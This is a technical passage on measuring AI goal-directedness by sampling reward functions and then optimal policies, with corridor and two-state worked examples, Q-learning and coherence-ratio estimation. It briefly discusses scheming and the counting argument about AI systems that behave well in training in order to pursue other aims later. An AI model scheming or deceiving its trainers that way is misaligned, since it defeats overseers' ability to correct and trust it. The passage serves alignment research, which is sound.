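# Sampling policies by sampling reward functions: the uniform ideal and what Q-learning does to it

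## Decision processes, policies and the ways of sampling them

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. AI safety researchers want to measure goal-directedness because several of the failures they worry about, such as a system deceiving its trainers to protect an unintended aim, require the system to have an aim. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes measuring it by random sampling. The method draws a goal at random, finds an optimal behaviour for that goal, and repeats this many times. It also draws behaviours at random without using a goal. A behaviour that appears far more often in the first sample than in the second is a candidate for the label "goal-directed".

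Sampling reward functions avoids relying on the mere existence of a goal that fits a behaviour. Every behaviour is optimal for some goal, if only the trivial one that values all outcomes equally, so the existence of such a goal doesn't show that the behaviour is goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related objection to definitions based only on behaviour. If a mouse can't reach the cheese, wandering at random does as well as searching for it, so these definitions can't distinguish the two. A measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives a score of zero to a mouse in a grid without cheese, but the paper replies that much depends on what counts as affecting a goal.

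Other researchers fix the goal in advance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places language-model agents in grids with a known target and measures the share of their moves that are optimal, which falls as the grids get larger and have more obstacles. This approach works only if the experimenter knows the agent's intended goal, while the sampling method is meant for cases where nobody knows it.

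### A corridor as a decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many textbooks count the reward function as part of the MDP. Sampling reward functions requires keeping it separate, because the reward varies while the environment stays fixed. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write MDP∖R for an MDP without its reward function.

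For example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, W (west), M (middle) and E (east). In each cell it can go left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Each action has only one possible result in each cell, so this MDP is deterministic.

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. The corridor has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them, and each can be written as three arrows. For example, →→← goes right in W and M and left in E. In general there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so ten states with four actions give 1,048,576. Taxi, a standard test environment in which a cab picks up a passenger on a small grid and drops them off, has 500 states and six actions, which give about 10^389 policies.

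A reward function defines the goal. A state-based reward assigns a number to each state, which makes three numbers for the corridor. A transition-based reward assigns a number to each move from a state, by an action, to a next state, which makes six. Under a state-based reward, two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state always tie. This is common in Taxi, where, as Xu and Rivera note, two of the six actions change nothing unless the cab is at the passenger's location or has brought the passenger to the destination.

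Rewards that come later count for less. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets by how much: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The value V of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of all rewards that the agent collects from there on, averaged over chance where the environment has any. The Q-value of a state and an action is the same sum if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the best achievable figures. In a deterministic MDP with state-based reward they obey

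Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state to which action a leads and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

If the reward is 1 in E and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, then an agent that stays in E forever collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. We can calculate the other values by working backwards from this one.

| Cell | Q\* for left | Q\* for right |
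|---|---|---|
| W | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| M | 7.29 | 9 |
| E | 9.1 | 10 |

Right has the highest value in every row, so →→→ is optimal, and no other policy matches it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) distinguishes an optimal policy, which no other policy beats, from a uniquely optimal policy, which beats every other policy. If the reward moves from E to M, the agent cannot stay in M, so the best it can do is step out on either side and come back. Left and right in M are both worth about 5.26. Two policies, →←← and →→←, are now optimal, but neither is uniquely optimal. They form the optimal set for this reward function, written Π\*(R).

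"Optimal" also depends on where the agent starts. With the reward back in E and the agent starting there, any policy that goes right in E collects the full 10, whatever it would do in the cells it never visits. Four policies pass that test. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reserves the term "uniformly optimal" for a policy that is optimal from all starting distributions at once, and only →→→ passes that. The optimal set Π\*(R) contains policies of this stricter kind. (The "uniformly" in this term has nothing to do with random draws.)

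Under the stricter condition, a policy belongs to Π\*(R) exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q\*-value for that state. We can therefore sample uniformly from Π\*(R) without listing its members, by choosing uniformly at random among the tied best actions in each state. This requires exact Q\*-values, because even a slight error can break a tie or create one. When the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, value iteration can compute these values to any desired precision by repeatedly applying the equation above to every state-action pair until the values converge.

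### Tabular Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the same table without knowing how the environment works. The agent starts with a table of guesses, usually zeros, with one row per state and one column per action. It moves about, and after each step it corrects the one entry it has just used. If it took action a in state s, received the reward r and arrived in s′, the correction is

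Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate and the old entry. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted largest entry in the next state's row. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that each update adds to the old entry.

In the corridor with the reward in E, let α be 0.1 and suppose the agent goes right in E. It stays there and receives 1, and the entry for right in E rises from 0 to 0.1. Later it goes right in M. The reward there is 0, but the best entry in row E is now 0.1, so the entry for right in M rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The true values are 10 and 9. The effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell at a time and shrinks at every step, so the agent needs many visits before the table comes close to these values.

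The agent also has to try actions that look bad so far. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest entry for the current state. If it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes meet certain conditions, the table converges to Q\*, but actual runs are finite. In their Taxi experiments, Xu and Rivera used a table of 500 rows and six columns, a step size of 0.01 and a discount rate of 0.99, and lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first half of the training episodes.

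At the end the experimenter discards the numbers and keeps the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry in each row. After the two corrections above, this policy already moves right in states M and E, which is correct. Row W still holds two zeros, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines the action there, not the reward function. If the rule picks the first column, the agent moves left into the wall.

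### Four recipes for a random policy

Four recipes combine these pieces. In the table, U[−1, 1] is the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The width of the range does not matter, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the optimal policies.

| Recipe | Reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| UPS (uniform policy sampling) | none | each action equally likely in each state, independently |
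| URS (uniform reward sampling) | every state or transition gets its own independent draw from U[−1, 1] | even draw from Π\*(R) |
| USS (uniform sparsity sampling) | a randomly chosen part of the states or transitions gets draws from U[−1, 1], the rest zero or nearly zero | even draw from Π\*(R) |
| UUS | only terminal states, those that end an episode, get draws from U[−1, 1] | the greedy policy of a training run |

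Xu and Rivera build the samplers from a common list of steps: choose how sparse the reward should be, choose which states or transitions receive it, draw the rewards, choose how far short of optimal a policy may fall, and draw a policy within that margin. URS drops the steps about sparsity. The exact versions drop the margin, which is included because real agents are rarely perfectly optimal for anything. Setting the reward to zero everywhere gives UPS, because every policy is then optimal.

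USS is more a family of distributions than a single one. In their small randomly generated MDPs, Xu and Rivera drew the number of rewarded transitions uniformly between one and all of them, so on average about half carried a reward. In Taxi they rewarded one state in a hundred and gave the rest tiny random rewards instead of zeros, to avoid having many policies that perform about equally well. (The paper prints the range of these tiny rewards as 10^−9 to 10^9. The upper limit must be a misprint, since rewards of that size would outweigh the main ones.) The tiny rewards break ties at random, but this is not guaranteed to treat the tied policies equally.

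The recipes for URS and USS describe an ideal. In Taxi, Xu and Rivera considered exact solution intractable, so they ran Q-learning on each sampled reward function and used the greedy policy instead of a draw from the optimal set. Taxi probably did not require this, since value iteration can easily handle a table of 3,000 entries, but in larger environments there is little alternative. This report calls the resulting distributions "learned URS" and "learned USS". The experiments include no exact version of UUS, which was introduced in the Taxi work together with Q-learning, as a sharper form of sparsity.

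The coherence ratio of a policy is its probability under one of these sampling methods divided by its probability under another, for instance URS over UPS. Xu and Rivera call this ratio goal-directedness, and they estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of sample.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

The names can be confusing because "uniform" can describe the rewards, the policies, or the choice among policies that are equally good for the same reward.

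URS draws each reward value independently from U[−1, 1], so it samples uniformly from the reward functions with values in that range.

Sampling reward functions can make some policies more likely than others. In the corridor with state-based rewards, M has the highest of the three rewards with probability 1/3. The optimal policy then alternates between M and the end with the higher reward, so →←← and →→← each have probability 1/6. Under UPS each has probability 1/8, so their coherence ratio is 4/3. The policy ←→← has a ratio of zero. Its three choices are optimal only if W's reward is at least M's, M's is at least E's, and E's is at least W's. This requires all three rewards to be equal, which has probability zero.

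Lazzati and Metelli prove the general point in their work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers in that field often assume that every reward function with entries between −1 and 1 is equally likely, which seems neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that in some environments two deterministic policies are optimal for unequal shares of those reward functions. They consider this a defect, because the assumption favours some behaviours before anything has been observed. To fix it, they limit the values and advantages that the rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves (an advantage is the Q-value of an action minus the value of its state). Over the resulting set of reward functions, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share.

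The method measures goal-directedness using the uneven probabilities that URS assigns to policies, so correcting this unevenness would make the measurement impossible. If every policy were equally likely after a draw of rewards, URS would coincide with UPS and the coherence ratio would be 1 for all policies.

The remaining sense concerns what happens once the reward is fixed. With the reward in M, →←← and →→← are equally good, and the ideal gives each a chance of one half. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the same rule in a different literature. Its "random agent" draws a utility function over final outcomes and then chooses uniformly among options with equal expected utility. This rule does not require a uniform draw of goals, and Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are uniformly distributed or even independent of one another. To model ignorance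 about an agent's goals, he assumes only what that ignorance clearly justifies: swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change the probability, no region of utility functions may have probability zero, and functions that value all outcomes alike must have probability zero, because a system indifferent to everything hardly counts as an agent.

Learned URS still draws each reward independently from U[−1, 1], but a training run now decides which policy represents each reward function. Q-learning need not return →←← as often as →→←, and it may return a policy that is not optimal. "Loss of uniformity" refers only to this change. The ideal is not uniform over policies in general, so an uneven distribution of trained policies is not by itself evidence of a problem.

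## Why sample rewards first: the reasoning behind the ideal definition

The coherence ratio depends on how often a policy is optimal across reward functions, not just on whether some reward function makes it optimal. If rewards attach to transitions, every policy is optimal for some reward function, even if we exclude the trivial goal that values all outcomes equally. We can simply copy the policy into the reward function by giving each move it makes a reward of 1 and every other move a reward of 0. The policy then collects 1 at every step, and no other policy does so from every starting state. In the corridor of three cells (W, M and E), this makes ←→← uniquely optimal, although it has no evident aim, since the agent stays in W if it starts there and otherwise shuttles between M and E.

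Drawing a reward function first, and then a policy that is optimal for it, determines how much each pair of reward function and optimal policy counts. We would still need a rule for this if we accepted only simple reward functions, because one policy can be optimal for many simple reward functions, and one simple reward function can have many optimal policies.

### What each draw contributes

URS gives a policy π the probability

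P(π | URS) = average over R of 1{π ∈ Π\*(R)} / |Π\*(R)|,

where 1{…} is 1 if π is optimal for R and 0 if it isn't, and |Π\*(R)| is the number of optimal policies. Each reward function carries the same total weight, and its optimal policies share that weight equally. In a deterministic MDP where every transition gets its own independent reward, ties have probability zero. The optimal set then almost always has one member, and the formula reduces to the share of reward functions for which π is optimal.

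Ties become common when most rewards are zero. Suppose only one cell of the corridor has a reward, each cell is equally likely to have it, and the reward is equally likely to be positive or negative. Four of the six combinations of cell and sign leave two optimal policies. With a negative reward in E, for example, the agent must go left in M and E but may go either way in W.

The second draw settles these cases. With an even draw, ←←← and →→→ each have probability 1/4, as they should, because the corridor looks the same from both ends. If a program always breaks ties by going left, ←←← rises to 1/3 and →→→ falls to 1/6. Nothing in the environment or the rewards favours left, so this difference comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule. If the reward is zero everywhere, the rule returns ←←← every time and gives it a coherence ratio of 8, even though the agent has nothing to pursue. An even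 draw gives every policy a ratio of 1.

The range of the rewards matters less. Its width doesn't affect the optimal policies, and any reward function with finite values can be scaled down to fit between −1 and 1, so a bounded range excludes no goal. Shifting the range doesn't change the optimal policies in the corridor either, because with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to the value of every cell under every policy. But shifting can change them in environments where episodes end, so there it matters that the range is centred on zero. If all rewards in Taxi were positive, for example, the agent would have a reason to avoid finishing.

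The ratio depends on the future consequences of actions. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. With independent rewards on transitions, each action in a state is then equally likely to be the best, independently of the other states, which gives UPS. With rewards on states, all actions tie, and choosing evenly among them also gives UPS. In both cases the ratio is 1 for every policy, so an agent with no foresight gets no credit for coherence under this definition.

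Xu and Rivera give a different argument that short-sighted policies score low. If a policy takes an action for its large immediate reward, they argue, many other policies take the same action in that state, and they must all share the probability. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because a policy belongs to the optimal set only if it is optimal in every state, and with independent rewards on transitions there is almost always just one such policy. Other policies that match it in a single state don't reduce its probability.

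### Turning the ratio into a classification problem

For the corridor we can work out the ratio by hand. Estimating it by counting samples is impractical in environments much larger than that. With ten states and four actions, a policy of average probability turns up about once in a million draws. To estimate its probability to within about 10 per cent, we need to see it around 100 times, which means sampling about a hundred million reward functions and solving each one.

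Starting from the policy and searching for reward functions that fit it is no easier, because a tiny change in reward can change which policies are optimal. Xu and Rivera describe an agent that earns a high reward by going from A through B to C, with two equally good paths from A to B. A tiny change to the reward on one path makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal.

They therefore estimate the ratio indirectly. Flip a fair coin, and draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. Someone who sees only the policy then has to guess how the coin fell. Let u be the probability of the policy under URS, v its probability under UPS, and p the probability of heads once we know the policy. Bayes' theorem gives

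p = 0.5u / (0.5u + 0.5v) = u / (u + v).

It follows that 1 − p = v / (u + v), and dividing one by the other gives

p / (1 − p) = u / v,

which is the coherence ratio. In the corridor with a reward on every cell, →←← has u = 1/6 and v = 1/8. Hence p = 4/7 and p / (1 − p) = 4/3, the same figure as direct division gives. A policy that URS never produces has p = 0 and a ratio of 0, and a policy equally common in both samples has p = 1/2 and a ratio of 1. As p approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

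The experimenter can therefore train a binary classifier whose output estimates p. They generate the same number of policies with each sampler, label each policy with its origin and train the classifier to predict the label. The classifier can learn from similarities between policies, so it doesn't need to see the same policy twice. If the samples are unequal, with a share q from URS, the experimenter has to multiply the odds p / (1 − p) by (1 − q) / q.

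The identity holds for the true p. A classifier can sort policies into the right groups and still give poor probabilities, and an output of 0.99 instead of 0.999 changes the ratio from 999 to 99. The ratio also depends on what information the classifier receives. Suppose it sees only that the policy moves → in M and ← in E. The policy could be →→←, with a ratio of 4/3, or ←→←, with a ratio of 0. The best possible classifier gives both policies a p of 2/5, and so a ratio of 2/3, the average of their true ratios. Xu and Rivera gave some of their classifiers only hand-picked features of a policy, such as how often it stays in place. Such a classifier measures how typical those features are of optimal policies, and only indirectly how typical the policy itself is.

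In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had earlier made the same kind of comparison for observed behaviour. They describe a system as a device if they model it directly as a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent if they model it through a goal that it optimises. They give each description a prior probability of one half and use the system's actions to calculate the probability that it is an agent. The odds are again a ratio of the probability of the actions if the system is an agent to their probability if it is a device. When several actions are equally good for a goal, their model agent chooses among them with equal probability, as in the second draw of URS.

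But their alternative to goals is richer than UPS. In their test, a triangle moves through a grid with four coloured balloons, and each of the four goals is to reach one of them. A device chooses its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move, which makes 24 situations and 4^24, or about 10^14, possible rules. One of these rules is to follow the wall, which applies the same reflex wherever the triangle meets a wall. UPS gives a wall-following policy no more probability than a policy with no pattern. If a wall-following policy happens to be optimal for many reward functions, its coherence ratio will be high even though a simple reflex explains it equally well. Xu and Rivera treat UPS as a rough approximation of the device model and concede that the original seems more elegant.

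### Sparse rewards, near-optimal policies and intermediate baselines

URS includes reward functions that assign an unrelated number to every transition, most of which nobody would ordinarily call goals. Xu and Rivera want to give more weight to simple reward functions. They measure simplicity by sparsity, because a function that assigns rewards to only a few transitions takes fewer numbers to specify than one that covers them all. They also expect sparse rewards to produce far-sighted policies, since the agent has to cross many unrewarded states to reach a reward. The same identity applies, with USS in place of URS.

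The ratio USS/URS measures something narrower, namely whether the rewards that suit a policy tend to be sparse, given that the policy suits some reward at all. Xu and Rivera mention that one could also obtain sparse rewards by drawing them from a high-variance distribution and possibly discarding those below a threshold.

Xu and Rivera also include a margin for near-optimal policies. The sampler draws a number ε between 0 and 1 and then a policy whose expected reward lies within ε of the optimum, for instance by stopping a training run early. A policy that is almost optimal for many reward functions would then score well. This step leaves open where the agent starts, which affects expected reward but not membership in Π\*(R). In their list of steps, Xu and Rivera also mention an ε-greedy policy, which mixes random actions into optimal ones. Such a policy isn't deterministic, so UPS can produce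 it only if the experimenter fixes the random choices once for each state.

An even draw from a near-optimal set also tends to return policies near the edge of the margin, increasingly so as the margin widens. With ten states, four actions and a single optimal policy, 30 policies differ from the optimal one in one state and 405 differ in two. If all of these fall within the margin, an even draw returns the optimal policy once in 436 draws on average. Early stopping does not necessarily have this effect, but it replaces the even draw with whatever the training procedure produces.

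Orseau and colleagues handle imperfection without a cut-off. Their agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and they average over all values of ε between 0 and 1. For one goal and T observed moves, of which T⁺ were among the best available, the averaging contributes a factor of

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ moves were the good ones. Further factors divide the probability among tied best actions and among the inferior ones. Consider ten moves with four actions each and one best action every time. If all ten are best, this agent is about 95,000 times as likely to produce them as random choice is. If two of the ten are wrong, it is still about 235 times as likely. Mistakes lower the score without reducing it to zero.

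Large ratios raise a practical problem. If a classifier can tell USS policies from UPS policies too easily, its outputs crowd together near 0 and 1, where small errors change the ratio greatly. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting the comparison:

USS/UPS = USS/URS × URS/UPS.

The equation is exact for every policy with a positive probability under URS and UPS. A ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a classifier output of p = 0.9999, and a small error that lowers p to 0.9998 halves the ratio. If the two factors are 100 each, each classifier only has to output about 0.99. The method helps only if URS lies between the other two distributions, so that neither comparison is trivially easy.

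They propose two more samplers that might serve as intermediate steps. Uniform trajectory sampling draws a path, then a reward function for which that path is optimal, then an optimal policy. Uniform value sampling gives every state a random value between −1 and 1, picks a reward function that produces these values, and then draws an optimal policy for it, which is easy because the values are already known. But many reward functions fit the same values, and they don't specify how to choose among them. If rewards are assigned to state-action pairs and can be any size, we can choose which action attains the value uniformly and independently in each state, which gives UPS again. Lazzati and Metelli likewise found that limiting values and advantages, instead of rewards, makes all deterministic policies optimal equally often.

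### Uniform over what?

The case for making the second draw uniform is strong, because the optimal policies for a given reward function form a definite, finite list. The first draw has no such list of reward functions to choose from, and what counts as "uniform" there depends on how we describe them.

Whether rewards are placed on states or transitions matters most. In the corridor, ←→← has probability zero under URS when rewards are on cells, but positive probability when they are on transitions. In the second case, the copied reward function makes ←→← strictly better than the other policies, so it remains optimal when all the rewards change slightly. Xu and Rivera put rewards on transitions in their small random MDPs and on states in Taxi, so the ratios from the two settings aren't on a common scale.

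In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a similar dependence in decision theory when asking what a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires would choose. In "small world" decisions, different acts can lead to the same outcome, while in "grand world" decisions, the outcomes also include which act the agent chose. Suppose that for every outcome some act is certain to bring it about, and that one further act has an uncertain result. In a small world, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, because the agent can choose its favourite outcome directly. In a grand world, infinitely many desires do, because the agent may care about how an outcome comes about. Rewards on states resemble the small world in this respect, and rewards on transitions resemble the grand world.

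The shape of the distribution matters too. If we count reward functions that differ only in scale as one goal, each goal is a direction in n-dimensional space, where n is the number of entries in the reward function. Drawing every entry from U[−1, 1] fills a cube, which extends √n times as far towards its corners as along its axes. A direction towards a corner, where all rewards have the same magnitude, therefore has n^(n/2) times the density of a direction along an axis, where only one reward is nonzero. This factor is about 5 for the three cells of the corridor and about 10^32 for the 40 state-action pairs of an MDP with ten states and four actions. Drawing the entries from a normal distribution with mean zero would give all directions the same density. Sampling rewards uniformly therefore favours some goals over others, by this definition of a goal, and gives especially little weight to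 the sparse rewards that Xu and Rivera later bring back with USS.

Some results stay the same under such changes. Whether →←← is optimal depends only on the order of the three rewards, so its probability stays 1/6 under any distribution that is symmetric across the cells and has no ties. The symmetry requirement is close to the swapping condition that Tarsney imposes on random utilities. The probability of ←←→, however, depends on how closely the draws cluster. For γ = 0.9, this policy requires W's reward to exceed E's, and E's reward to exceed 0.1 times M's plus 0.9 times W's.

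Gallow's theorems also differ in how much they assume about the distribution. Gallow requires randomly sampled desires to give every outcome the same expected desirability, to be distributed symmetrically around that value, and to be independent across outcomes. Independent draws from U[−1, 1] meet these conditions, which are enough to show that the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. The result that the agent favours acts that leave less to chance also assumes a normal distribution. A coherence ratio that holds under several reasonable distributions deserves more trust than one calculated under U[−1, 1] alone.

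### Weighting goals by simplicity

Another answer is to give up equal weights. Orseau and colleagues use them for their four balloons, but for an unlimited set of goals they suggest a prior in the style of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. A goal u gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length in bits of its shortest description in a chosen programming language, so each additional bit halves the weight. "Win at Go" is a short description, while a network trained to play Go well is a long list of numbers. Describing the network as an agent with that goal is therefore shorter than listing its numbers, even if it only reacts to the board in front of it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the temperature near the setting" is about as short as the rule for switching on the heating.

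This prior can blur the distinction between agents and devices if devices are weighted in the same way. One possible device is an interpreter, a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions for it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's fixed length. A speed prior, which also penalises long computations, weakens this effect. But it may make everything look like an agent, because it penalises the device's computation and not the planning done in the agent model. One suggested correction is to square the weight of each goal, to 2^(−2ℓ(u)), which shows how much the classification depends on the way length and computation are penalised.

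Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, uses description length differently. Her 2023 definition, as Xu and Rivera present it, compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of a goal that explains it. Leaving aside the choice of universal machine, which the full definition also varies, it is

g(π) = max over u of [ min K(π′) − K(u) ].

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and π′ ranges over all policies that do at least as well as π at the goal u. A policy scores highly if some goal with a short program can only be achieved as well as π achieves it by policies that need long programs. A random policy scores near zero because any goal that singles it out is about as long as the policy itself. The copied reward function from the start of this section therefore doesn't raise the score, and computing the score doesn't require sampling goals.

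However, nobody can compute the score, because no algorithm finds the shortest program in general and the definition also takes a maximum over all goals and machines. Description lengths also depend on the programming language, though changing the language changes them by at most a constant. That constant matters little for a long trajectory or a very complex policy, but in a corridor with eight policies it can easily reverse the ranking. USS is a crude substitute that experimenters can run.

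### Is indifference over goals justified?

Giving every reward function the same weight looks like an application of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle is central to a dispute about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to the counting argument, far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer.

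Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. By the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never generalise, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and generalise. They consider a network trained on 992 of the 100 million problems of adding two four-digit numbers. The functions that get those 992 right and most of the rest wrong vastly outnumber the ones that generalise, yet networks learn to add. They also point to an image of a network's training in which nearby solutions fit the training data perfectly but do little better than chance on new data, while ordinary training found one with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Training evidently doesn't draw evenly from the functions that fit the training data.

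Their philosophical objection is that indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The question has no definite answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints evenly on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a point evenly along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint evenly in the disk.

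Defenders of counting have two main replies. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves more bits free and so more complete programs contain it. Another replies that any probabilistic argument needs some measure, and that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. A sceptic in the same discussion asks what counting still contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. The 2026 post's author answers a similar defence with an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily because selection favours them.

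These objections apply less to the coherence ratio than to the counting argument, because the ratio doesn't predict which goals an AI system will acquire. The sampling process in URS is fully specified, so "random reward function" is as definite as a chord drawn by one of Bertrand's three methods. The equal prior odds in the classifier identity are also a setting of the experiment, not an estimate of how many real systems have goals. But indifference gives no reason to regard this sampling process as the right standard. Gallow is similarly careful, granting randomly drawn desires only for the sake of argument and accepting as a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it than to have some arbitrary desire.

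The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to whatever is explanatorily fundamental, an idea Belrose and Pope discuss but don't accept. On his proposal, if a system's goals cause its behaviour, the even distribution should be over goals, as in URS. Belrose and Pope think that talk of goals merely summarises patterns of behaviour, and on that view there is no special reason to think URS describes how policies arise. The ratio can still measure how closely a policy resembles those that optimisation produces, but a high value would not show that the system contains a goal. Using the ratio to estimate the probability that it does would require a realistic prior over how systems come to behave as they do.

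The evidence from neural networks bears more directly on the second draw, which picks a policy from the optimal set. When a training run picks the policy, treating this draw as even assumes that training is equally likely to produce each optimal policy. The addition example gives a concrete reason to doubt assumptions like this.

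## Which policies the ideal distribution favours: exact calculations and theorems

We need to know what URS looks like when we solve every reward function exactly before we can ask how a training run distorts it. In very small environments, we can calculate the probabilities by hand. In larger ones this is infeasible, but several theorems show which behaviour URS favours, and one shows when it favours none.

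### Two states, four policies

Consider an environment with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or switch, which makes four transitions. URS gives each transition an independent reward drawn from U[−1, 1]. Let a be the reward for staying in A, b for staying in B, c for switching from A to B, and d for switching from B to A.

There are four deterministic policies, written here with the action in A first. Stay/switch goes to A and stays there, and switch/stay goes to B and stays there. Stay/stay stays wherever it starts, and switch/switch alternates between A and B forever. UPS gives each policy a probability of 1/4.

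A policy is optimal if changing its action in a single state never improves it. Under stay/stay, an agent in A collects a in every step, which is worth a/(1 − γ). If it switches once and then stays in B, it collects c + γb/(1 − γ). Comparing the two, and doing the same for B, gives two conditions:

a ≥ (1 − γ)c + γb and b ≥ (1 − γ)d + γa.

With γ = 0.9, these conditions can both hold only if a and b differ by at most 0.2. Otherwise the agent in the worse state gains by moving, because the better reward it collects from then on outweighs the one-time loss from the move.

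To find the probability, fix a and b. The conditions then set upper limits on c and d, namely x = (a − γb)/(1 − γ) and y = (b − γa)/(1 − γ). A draw from U[−1, 1] falls below x with probability (1 + x)/2, or with probability 0 or 1 if x lies outside the range. We have to average the product of the two probabilities over all values of a and b. The limits x and y have the same sum as a and b but lie (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as far apart, and this stretching puts the inverse factor in front of the integral. In what remains, the cases where both limits lie within the range contribute 1/4, and the cases where one of them exceeds 1 contribute γ/3. The result is

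P(stay/stay) = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) × (1/4 + γ/3) = (1 − γ)(3 + 4γ) / (12(1 + γ)).

Switch/switch is easier. Its conditions are

a ≤ (c + γd)/(1 + γ) and b ≤ (d + γc)/(1 + γ).

Both right-hand sides are weighted averages of c and d, so they never leave the range, and each condition holds with probability 1/2. If the conditions were independent, both would hold with probability 1/4. But high values of c and d help to satisfy both at once. The product of the two right-hand sides is 2γ/(3(1 + γ)²) on average, and a quarter of this comes on top:

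P(switch/switch) = 1/4 + γ/(6(1 + γ)²).

The other two policies are mirror images of each other, so they share the rest equally.

| γ | stay/stay | switch/switch | stay/switch and switch/stay, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| 0.9 | 0.029 | 0.292 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.292 | 0.353 |

At γ = 0.9, the coherence ratios of URS to UPS are therefore about 0.12 for stay/stay, 1.17 for switch/switch and 1.36 for each of the two policies that settle in one state. Under URS, switch/switch is the most likely of the four policies when γ is below 1/2, ties with the two settling policies at 1/2, and is less likely than either of them above 1/2.

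A patient agent's return depends mainly on which loop it ends up in. It can stay in A, stay in B, or go back and forth. Going back and forth earns the average of two draws, and an average is less often extreme than a single draw, so this loop is best less often than either of the others. In the limit, its probability of being best is 7/24, compared with 17/48 for each of the others. Stay/stay uses two different loops depending on where it starts, and these are almost never equally good, so stay/stay is almost never optimal.

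### The same environment with rewards on states

If rewards depend only on the current state, the distribution is much more lopsided. For any γ above 0, the agent should go to whichever state has the higher reward and stay there. Stay/switch is optimal when A has the higher reward and switch/stay is optimal when B does, so each has probability 1/2 and a coherence ratio of 2. The other two policies are optimal only if both states have the same reward, which has probability zero.

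At γ = 0, however, URS coincides with UPS, so the distribution jumps as soon as γ rises above 0, whereas with rewards on transitions it changes gradually. Exact URS selects the better action however small its advantage, and just above 0 that advantage is only γ times the difference between the two rewards. This matters for Q-learning, because a method whose value estimates have larger errors than that can't reproduce the jump.

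The two versions also differ in how well they match a rival definition of coherence. Xu and Rivera mention a test by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which counts a policy as coherent in the long term if, without any immediate payoffs, we can assign the states values that are consistent with the policy. Each state must then be worth as much as the best state the agent can move to from it. Switch/switch fails this test, because leaving A for B implies that B is worth more, and leaving B for A implies the opposite. Stay/stay passes only if both states are worth the same, which amounts to having no preference. Only the two settling policies pass in a meaningful way, and URS selects the same two with rewards on states. With rewards on transitions, URS also gives switch/switch an above-average score, since the agent may be rewarded just for moving.

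### Probability as volume

Every reward function for the two-state environment is a point in a four-dimensional cube, with one axis for each of a, b, c and d. Ignoring ties, a policy's probability under URS is the share of the cube's volume in which that policy is optimal.

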